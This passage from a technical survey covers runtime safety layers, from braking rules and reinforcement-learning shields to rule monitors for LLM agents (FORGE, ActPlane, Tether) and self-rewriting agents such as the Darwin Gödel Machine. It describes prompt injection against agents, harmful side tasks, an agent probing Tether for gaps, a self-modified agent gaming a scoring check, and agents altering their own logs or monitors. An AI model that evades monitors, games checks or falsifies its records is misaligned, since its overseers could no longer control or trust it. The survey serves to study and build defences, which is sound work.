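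The designer also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. After a tenth of a second of braking, this car would be 26.01 metres away at 19.4 m/s, and the rule would permit the learned controller to drive again. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "unlatched" for a design that returns control as soon as the rule permits. Such a design can switch abruptly back and forth between the two controllers, which may wear out parts and annoy passengers. A latched design keeps the baseline controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as approval from a human operator.

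The rule holds for any learned controller, including a malicious one or one that somebody retrains every night. Engineers therefore do not have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the main benefits of runtime assurance. A change to the car does require new verification. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) models the same condition with an added term for disturbances. If a slope can add 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration and take 1 m/s² from its braking, the required distance rises to about 31.5 metres, and a rule that ignores the slope can let the car crash. Checking less often increases the distance even more. With one check per second and no slope, the learned controller would have to give up control at about 51 metres.

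### Shielding a learner

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Without protection, the learner may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a fixed program, called a shield, placed between the learner and its environment both during training and afterwards. The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after it and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

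Software computes the shield in advance from a safety property and a rough model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. A state is safe if the controller can satisfy the property forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks only actions that could lead out of the safe states.

One of their examples is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, water may or may not flow out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because, at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. The level is still safe at 94 litres, but if the valve opened then, the controller could not guarantee that it would stay safe.

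Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. A learner driving a car around a block never crashed with a shield and learned faster than one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface and didn't change the learner's performance. Shielded learners found the best way to run a water tank sooner than unshielded ones did. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the shielded learner found the best path only when it could submit three ranked actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected.

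Shielding does not necessarily make the learner itself safe. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the learner receives the reward for the safe one, the learner may keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that even penalties would stop the learner from choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. A long record of safe operation behind a shield is therefore weak evidence about what the learner would do without it.

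They say the main drawback is the need for a model of which actions are unsafe. Recent research has tried to make such models easier to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of a simulated grid world automatically, with a single function call, and computes the shield once before training. Its examples include a slippery floor beside lava, where the shield limits the probability of an accident, and an adversary that tries to catch the agent. Because the shield accounts for the worst the adversary could do, the learner can focus on its task. This automation requires the environment to be a small program whose rules are available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on harder cases, including environments that the agent can only partly observe and environments with unknown dynamics.

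### Monitors derived from a proof

A shield can fail if its model is wrong, so it helps to check the model while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, did this with two monitors derived from a computer-checked proof about a controller and its physical surroundings. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the last movement matched the equations in the proof. As long as the movements match, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer proved that a learner under these monitors never enters an unsafe state if the equations describe the environment accurately.

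They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. After training, they started the car from each of 12,848 positions in which a crash was avoidable. They then repeated the experiment with an error that the model did not include: at each step, the distance between the cars had a 5 percent chance of suddenly shrinking by two units. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

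| Model | Monitors | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But the car with monitors lost the car ahead from 96 percent of the starting positions. Fulton and Platzer write that there were fewer such failures with monitors, but their figures show more. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the monitors, because the learner used a very simple algorithm and crashed from most positions without them. The experiment supports the safety theorem but gives little idea of how much a monitor would impair a competent driver's performance.

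When the model monitor detects a mismatch, this design lets the learner take any action. The proof no longer applies, so actions it showed to be safe may be unsafe. In a variant, the learner also received a reward for returning to conditions the model describes. With a 50 percent error rate, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

More recent work applies the same tools to neural networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) starts from a proof that a model of highway driving never leads to a collision, however long the car drives, and examines what the proof implies for neural-network controllers. It discusses differences between the model and the simulator separately, because a proof about the model applies to the simulator only where the two agree.

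### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example already in use, with public results. It takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

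The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the two meet, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16 this is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

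In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. These figures come from organizations that promote the technology, but other operators are adopting it. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

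Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel necessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a successful recovery.

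Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple controller can rescue a complex one, but weaker evidence about containment. Pilots want to avoid the ground, so the designers could let them interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. If a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on fails, automatic recovery turns off and the pilot keeps control. The owner of an untrusted agent would instead want the agent to be unable to switch off its monitor, and to be halted if the monitor fails.

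### Agents that write software

Auto GCAS works because engineers know how an F-16 flies, a single manoeuvre is enough, and flying away from the ground is almost always safe. An agent that writes software only partly meets these conditions.

The environment inside a sandbox is in some ways better understood than a road. An operating system has defined rules for deleting a file, and those rules do not wear out as a car's brakes do. But no checker can reliably predict what every program the agent writes will do. Outside the sandbox, owners have no comparable model of how a customer will respond to an email or how a live service will behave after a code change. Without such a model, it is hard to build a shield that plans ahead, as the one for the water tank does.

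Physics also limits how much can go wrong between two checks. The car in the braking example can gain only 0.2 m/s, but a single command from an agent can delete one file or a whole disk, so the owner has to create a limit. Suppose an agent has a budget of 50 dollars a day, the fixed layer receives a spending total once an hour, and the payment service refuses to pay out more than 20 dollars an hour. The braking rule, applied to dollars instead of metres, then requires the fixed layer to stop the agent at any check where it has already spent more than 30 dollars, because it could spend another 20 before the next check. Without the hourly cap, the agent could spend more than the whole budget between two checks.

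The rule still holds when an agent rewrites its prompts or retrains its model, which is like changing a car's driver. Gaining access to a second payment account is like fitting a stronger engine, so the owner has to recalculate the limit. The fixed layer should therefore control what the agent can reach, even if the agent is free to rewrite everything else.

The number of possible actions is a bigger difference. A valve has two positions and the simulated car had three commands, so a shield can list the safe ones at every step. An agent that types commands into a terminal can produce an unlimited number of them. The fixed layer can still inspect each command after the agent proposes it, or the owner can replace the terminal with a few narrow tools. These tools make checking easier but prevent the agent from doing some useful work.

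Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which only bring a system out of danger, from reversionary controllers, which also finish the job in a simpler way. Software agents often have a good recovery option, because the fixed layer can stop the agent and restore the files from a saved copy. Restoring files can't undo a sent email or a paid bill, so the fixed layer has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

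A reversionary controller, the simple backup that takes over from a complex one, is harder to find for a coding agent. Bubble Sort can replace a faster sorting program because sorting has an exact definition and a simple solution. A task like fixing a bug usually has neither, and a test suite checks only part of what the owner wants. The owner could hand the work to the last approved version of the agent, much as the Boeing 777 falls back on older control laws, but that version would have only a record of use, not a proof that it is correct.

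All the physical examples also depend on measurements that the untrusted controller cannot falsify. The learned controller in the car can choose a bad speed, but it cannot change the distance sensor's reading. A software agent, however, may be able to write to the logs, test results or spending records that describe its own work. The fixed layer in the budget example should therefore read the total from the payment service, not from a file in the agent's folder.

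## Tests of deterministic rules on tool-using agents

The owner of a language-model agent can write rules about its actions, such as which emails may leave the company or what must happen before a code change. Since 2025, several research groups have put a fixed layer of such rules around agents and measured the results. Most of these layers work much like security automata, comparing each action with the rules and a record of earlier events. Some check the agent's tool calls, while others work underneath the tools, in the operating system.

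### Rules on tool calls

A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about such requests. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For example, when an agent attempts to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, pause until the user confirms. A rule can also stop the agent, run an action chosen in advance, or ask a language model to reconsider, though a rule set that uses this last option is not fully deterministic.

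Wang and colleagues wrote rules for agents that run code, control simulated household robots and drive simulated cars. The rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions on RedCode-Exec, a set of prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. They also stopped every hazardous action in ten categories of household task and kept the cars within the law in every scenario. The checks took milliseconds. These test sets concentrate on dangerous situations, so the results show more about whether the rules catch known hazards than about whether they interfere with ordinary work.

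Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, records events in a graph because whether an action is safe can depend on what led to it. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an edge to any later event it may have influenced. Everything in the model's input counts as an influence on its output, whether or not the model used it.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a database query language in which a rule can refer to itself. One rule marks an event as tainted if it contains untrusted text or depends on a tainted event, and a similar rule tracks secrets. Another rule denies any external email that is tainted and carries secrets. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing planted instructions, opens a secret file and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE traces the email's dependencies back to both sources and blocks the email. The agent receives an explanation and can try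 something else.

In a small test of this situation, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini sent out top-secret plans in all five trials, despite an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. With FORGE, it sent out nothing under any of three rule configurations and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. The mean time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

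A larger test shows a much greater downside. AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the tools return. Palumbo and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o five times through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every condition below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, itself a simple defence.

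| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules on where each argument came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The same engine enforced both FORGE rule sets, so the difference of 29 percentage points in completed work comes from the rules. The strict set forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The other set allows them if the user or another approved source supplied the destination or target. Even under this second set, the agent failed to complete a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. The model-based filter let the agent complete more tasks but also let through more attacks,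 and an owner could reasonably prefer either approach.

The benchmark counts some attacks as successes even though FORGE blocked every harmful call. Excluding those, the success rate was 0.3 percent with the strict rules and 0.2 percent with the more permissive ones. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. Mean running time rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 seconds with the more permissive rules and 10.2 seconds with the strict ones.

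Rules about procedure can have much smaller drawbacks. In a system of five agents that assesses drug side effects, Palumbo and colleagues required an agent to obtain approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced the rule, it blocked all such queries, and the agents obtained approval and tried again. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but with it the mean time rose from 59 to 67 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

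### When blocking an action raises task success

Blocking an action can also help the agent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a long written policy. The airline's tools do not enforce that policy. For example, the cancellation tool cancels a booking even when the fare rules forbid it, and returns no error. In 78 percent of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

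The four added gates are short functions that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow the call or reject it with a reason. They check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. The gates make no model calls, so they add only a few database reads.

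The agent succeeded in 42.0 percent of 250 trials with the gates, up from 29.6 percent without them. A repeat with 750 new trials per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The rate on the other 24 tasks rose by five points, which may be chance. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose even more than the overall success rate, from 8 to 26 percent.

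The gates helped because the forbidden change would have made the result wrong, and the agent could still find a permitted way to finish. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gate checks the database instead of relying on what the customer says, so agents with the gates succeeded in 16 of 16 trials, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and never finished.

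Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. Reddy and colleagues found that success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with gates, largely because a faulty gate rejected corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Their gate rejected nothing in 200 entries from another benchmark, which tests whether models call functions correctly.

FORGE produced a similar pattern with different rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on both customer-service domains. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline but only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the retailer. On the airline tasks, success rose from 38.6 to 69.7 percent for the model-task pairs in which FORGE blocked at least one action and stayed at 84.8 percent for the rest. GPT-5.2, which both groups tested on the airline tasks, gained 10.4 points with the four gates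 and 14.5 with FORGE. Mean running time rose by less than 7 percent in either domain, and FORGE's decisions typically took less than a millisecond.

These gains depend on the rules matching the grading. Both groups derived their rules from the policy that also determines each task's correct outcome, and Reddy and colleagues note that they did not test their gates on new tasks. If an owner's rule protects someone other than the customer, blocking an action may leave the customer's task undone.

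Like Auto GCAS, their gates fail open, so a tool call goes ahead if the gate crashes. That is unsuitable for containment.

### Rules in the operating system

A monitor that reads tool calls may show only that the agent has asked to run a certain script. The script could delete files, commit code or contact a server without making another tool call. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore place their checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles requests to start programs, open files and connect to the network. ActPlane compiles its rules into a form that the Linux kernel can check at each request.

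To enforce the rule "run the tests before committing" in a Go project, ActPlane has the kernel terminate any attempt to run the commit command unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file. If the agent edits a source file after passing the tests, it must rerun them before committing. The rule also applies to commits inside a script, because they start the same program as commits the agent types directly.

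ActPlane also attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. A program that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label and passes it to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then forbid anything with the label from connecting to an outside server. The kernel can block a forbidden operation before it happens, terminate the program or notify the agent.

To compare ActPlane with checks at the tool level, Zheng and colleagues selected 38 rules from real software projects and generated five work records for each. Two complied with the rule and three broke it, directly, through a script or inside a file that looked harmless. They replayed each record to an agent, let it continue for up to five steps, and had a language model judge whether the outcome was right. The outcome was right in 75.8 percent of cases with ActPlane, 48.4 percent with a model that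 judged each call, 45.3 percent with text-pattern matching, and 48.9 percent with an information-flow monitor for tool calls.

ActPlane detected 77 percent of the violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for the tool-level systems, which caught almost none of the indirect ones. The comparison favours ActPlane because two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, and all the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 compliant records, while the other systems mishandled 24 to 28.

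Much of the benefit came from telling the agent what it had done wrong. When ActPlane gave only a generic refusal, it detected nearly as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31 percent of those cases, compared with nearly 98 percent when it received an explanation. But the explanations also raised the number of mishandled compliant records from 1 to 18, probably because the agent followed mistaken advice.

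In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace tasks that invited harmful actions. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote rules based on the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74 percent). Its rules also fired on 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The 28 misses involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside services that the kernel checks did not cover.

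ActPlane slowed a typical agent workload by 1.9 percent with 32 active rules. Building the Linux kernel, which starts programs and opens files constantly, took 6.5 percent longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4 percent.

### Trying each action in a throwaway sandbox

Tether, a terminal monitor by Sistla and colleagues, runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and records the requests the command makes to the kernel. A local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether translates the recorded kernel requests into simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks them against the rules. If the rules permit the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Tether is a practical version of the edit automaton, which holds actions back until it can determine whether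 they are allowed.

The evaluation used recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents administer computers and work on software. In some runs the agent did only its assigned job, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Sistla and colleagues replayed the runs through Tether and Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They tested Auto Mode both with its default instructions and with Tether's rules added.

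| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode, with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode, with Tether's rules | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Overall, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7 percent of the 1,590 harmless ones. It clearly led on MonitoringBenchHonest, but on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's rules blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether, though it missed two attacks. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run in repeated tests, and it did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

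These figures cover only runs that were "in scope". Sistla and colleagues first excluded runs that depended on outside services they could not imitate, and runs they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground, left a record that Tether could capture, and had effects that Tether could model. This left out two large groups of attacks:

- Some attacks consist of harmful content in a permitted place, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Every system operation is legitimate, so only a reader who understands the code could object. Among the remaining runs that they could replay, 28.2 percent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena required this kind of judgement.
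- Other runs used background programs or databases, whose internal workings Tether does not track. This applied to another 36.3 and 71.5 percent. Tether can detect that an agent is using one of these channels and block it or ask the user, but it cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones.

So "all in-scope attacks" means all the attacks whose effects were of the kinds Tether tracks. An owner could forbid all background programs and databases, but this would stop a good deal of ordinary software work, which the 4.7 percent figure does not take into account.

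The figure for harmless runs may also be too favorable, because Sistla and colleagues refined the rules on runs from the same benchmarks until the rules no longer blocked too much. They did not, however, use any information about the harmful side tasks when they set permissions for each job. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the job had not requested, and 7 involved connections to undeclared servers. An owner might well want to know about such changes and connections. In the other 17, a broad search opened sensitive files, and Tether had to treat the agent as having read them.

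Even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack and Tether performs as well as in this test, it will block that run and about 47 harmless ones, and the user will have to deal with every interruption.

Another limitation of replaying recorded runs is that the agent cannot respond to a refusal. The main experiment therefore does not measure how often an agent recovers and finishes its job, which the FORGE and ActPlane tests do measure. In a separate exercise, an agent tried to get past Tether in ten simple tasks. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version, and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it exposed. They also report that the tool for recording kernel requests slowed their experiments considerably, and suggest replacing it.

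### What each level can observe

Tool-call monitors have more information about the purpose of an action, and operating-system monitors have more about its effects.

| What the agent does | Monitor on tool calls | Monitor in the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels an airline booking | Has the booking number and can look up the fare rules | Records a connection to the airline's server |
| Runs a script that commits code | Has the request to run the script | Detects the start of the commit program |
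| Copies a secret file and uploads the copy | May miss copying that happens inside a program | Can carry the secret label over to the copy |
| Adds a subtle flaw to a file it may edit | Can inspect the text but has no exact test for the flaw | Records a permitted change |

Most of the important rules for an airline's customer-service agent concern bookings and payments, which an operating system does not represent, so the tool level is the natural place to enforce them. A tool-level check misses too much when an agent has a terminal, because a single command can do almost anything. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through the tool systems and network libraries it monitors. An agent with both booking tools and a terminal needs rules at the tool level and at the operating-system level.

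None of these monitors can detect the subtle flaw in the last row of the table, but FORGE can reduce the risk by requiring certain steps. In one demonstration, Palumbo and colleagues used it to block a coding agent from publishing its work until security scanners had passed every recent edit. One scanner found a flaw that would have let outsiders tamper with database queries, and the agent repaired it, but any flaw the scanners miss still gets through.

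### From written instructions to exact rules

Most owners start with instructions in ordinary language, and someone has to turn these into conditions that code can test.

Zheng and colleagues examined the agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Of these, 17 percent concern matters such as reasoning or writing style, and 38 percent require inspecting a file's contents. ActPlane can enforce only the remaining 45 percent, which concern single operations, such as a ban on deleting certain data, or relations between operations, such as testing before a commit.

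Among instructions with effects that a computer could observe, only 26 percent named every command, file or pattern that a rule would need. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone supplies the project's test command. Other instructions, such as a ban on updating software components without approval, depend on the current job.

Language models can do much of this translation cheaply. An agent based on GPT-5.5 turned 607 instructions into ActPlane rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents each. Every rule compiled, all but two on the first attempt, but a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing. When Zheng and colleagues tested model-written rules on the work records, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 errors on compliant records, and overly narrow ones missed violations. One round of corrections raised the detection rate from 77 to 95 percent,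 although the corrections used evidence from the same records.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentSpec, rules written by people stopped all the hazardous household actions, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model identified 71 percent of them. About 96 percent of the actions that the o1 rules flagged were hazardous. In the driving tests, o1's rules kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

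People also make mistakes when they write rules. When Reddy and colleagues compared their gates' decisions with the correct solutions, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. They found the problem by auditing each gate separately. The overall improvement in task success would have hidden it.

Rules about conversation are particularly hard to write as code. The airline policy requires the agent to obtain the customer's consent before changing a booking, but customers can agree in many different ways. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the policy's requirements concern procedures such as consent, summaries and checks that must come first. Code can easily confirm that the agent looked up a booking, but not that the customer understood and accepted a summary of it. The paper criticizes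 an earlier version of FORGE for searching the conversation for keywords, which fails when a customer uses other words. The airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues now describe accept a confirmation anywhere in the relevant conversation, even if it concerned a different booking.

Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, a system of fixed Python checks that examine a call's arguments but not the conversation. With ToolGuard, the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four trials rose from 46 to 52 percent for GPT 5.4, but fell from 72 to 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48 to 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 26 tasks that required a legitimate change, Claude reliably completed 13 without the checks and only 5 with them.

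Their own system uses a second language model that reads the whole conversation, and it raised the scores to 58, 78 and 60 percent. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of this model, it let the agent complete none of the legitimate changes in 104 runs. The fixed checks therefore lacked information that even a better reasoner would have needed. These results are good evidence for using a model to interpret consent in customer service, but weaker evidence for relying on one to contain an agent, because the tests mostly involved honest users and a language model still gives the verdicts.

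Sometimes the owner can redesign the procedure so that no interpretation is needed. If the fixed layer shows the customer the proposed change and waits for them to press a button, ordinary code can check whether they consented. AgentSpec's pause before a bank transfer works this way.

Formal analysis can catch some bad rules before they are used. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each written requirement has a rule and that each rule has a basis in the text, then searching for contradictions and redundant rules. Sistla and colleagues proved that Tether's 24 rules satisfy seven broader requirements, including that no secret data leaves the machine. They point out that the security community took about five years to develop practical rules for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

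### What the tests imply for self-modifying agents

None of these experiments tested whether the rules still worked after an agent had accumulated lasting changes to itself. FORGE and Tether assume that the agent cannot alter the monitor or its rules, and the recorded agents in Tether's main test could not change.

ActPlane comes closest to testing a self-modifying agent, because it lets an agent write some of its own rules. A new rule may add a restriction but may not remove or weaken one the agent inherited, and the kernel checks each proposed change. In a test on 21 programming tasks, one agent submitted 110 such changes while supervising another. This shows that rules can change during a job within fixed limits. But the supervising agent was trying to help, and it edited rules, not its own memory, tools or weights.

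Palumbo and colleagues also demonstrated FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal assistant with persistent memory. They divided the assistant into four agents with separate memories and checked the messages between them. They ran two privacy scenarios but did not follow the agents as their memories grew.

Tests with different models offer some indirect evidence about self-modifying agents, because replacing the model is a more drastic change than most agents can make to themselves. ActPlane scored 75.8 percent with one model and 77.4 percent with another. The four airline gates helped both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, but Reddy and colleagues chose them using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks after a gate intervened. As the theory predicts, a correct rule still holds after the agent changes, but how much work it blocks needs to be measured again.

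New tools are more likely to get around rules on tool calls than rules on files and network connections, because a tool that runs inside the sandbox still has to go through the operating system to reach files or the network.

Tether's restrictions could also carry over between sessions if it saved its labels with the agent's notes. Sistla and colleagues did not test this, because they started every run with fresh labels.

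## Agents that edit themselves above a protected core

Researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own programs. Most of these systems prevent the agent from changing some of the code and require each rewrite to meet a condition before it takes effect. The earliest design, which remains theoretical, required a mathematical proof. Working systems require much less, and one of the most recent requires by default only that the new code builds into a runnable program without errors.

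### Proof before every rewrite

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber describes a program in which one part works on the machine's task and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function *u*. Typically, *u* is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

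The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has a proof of this statement:

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present code and go on searching)

The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might still find, so the proof also shows that the machine would not do better by waiting. The proof should be easy in some cases. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for the rest of a long life, the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly.

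Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite almost all of itself, including its proof searcher. It can even replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. The only exceptions are a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the store for incoming data. Schmidhuber's argument that the rewrites are optimal depends on there being "no unmodifiable software at all".

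An owner who wants a limit to survive every rewrite therefore has to express it correctly in the utility function before the machine starts. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, repeating a single action forever earns the most reward, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. With a fixed layer, the owner could still correct a badly chosen rule later.

Requiring proof also rules out many useful changes. Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that a strict reading of Rice's theorem would leave only trivial improvements. He replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, which hardly matter to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he noted that no practical implementation existed yet.

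### Tests instead of proofs

Language models made self-rewriting practical, but without proof that each change is an improvement. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an agent with no protected core access to all of its own code while it ran, including the routine it used to improve itself. In 100 attempts to improve at mathematics problems, its performance dropped temporarily in 92 and finished below the starting level in 14. Another 4 ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had changed its improvement routine and could no longer use it. When the researchers lifted the restrictions they had set for a fair comparison, scores rose sharply, mainly because the agent began calling more powerful models in some tasks. Yin and colleagues recommend a sandbox and clear limits on what such an agent may change.

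The Darwin Gödel Machine kept more of the system fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let it rewrite its own Python code, which contained its tools, prompts and working methods. An outer program that the agent could not change ran this cycle 80 times:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
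2. A fixed routine analyses the parent's code and test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. The outer program adds the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent's share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Among other changes, the agent gave itself a more precise editing tool and learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original agent solving 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

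The researchers deliberately set a loose condition for entering the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule that admitted only immediate improvements would have ended the lineage that produced it. The researchers could tolerate bad versions because every version ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit and limited network access, and they never used any of them for real work. An owner whose agent is already serving customers can tolerate fewer bad versions.

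Zhang and colleagues left the archive and the choice of parents fixed to save computing power, not for safety, and they suggest that later systems could edit these too. They also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. In a side experiment, the agent could edit code that a scoring check depended on, and one version earned a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. An unmodifiable evaluator would therefore also need records that the agent cannot alter.

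Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enlarged the editable part in *Hyperagents* by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. They did this because the older system's fixed routine suited programming but not other work. The new agents improved at programming, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also added features such as persistent memory and a record of past performance to their own improvement procedure. The language model and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment that let the system improve it.

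### How Exo divides the harness

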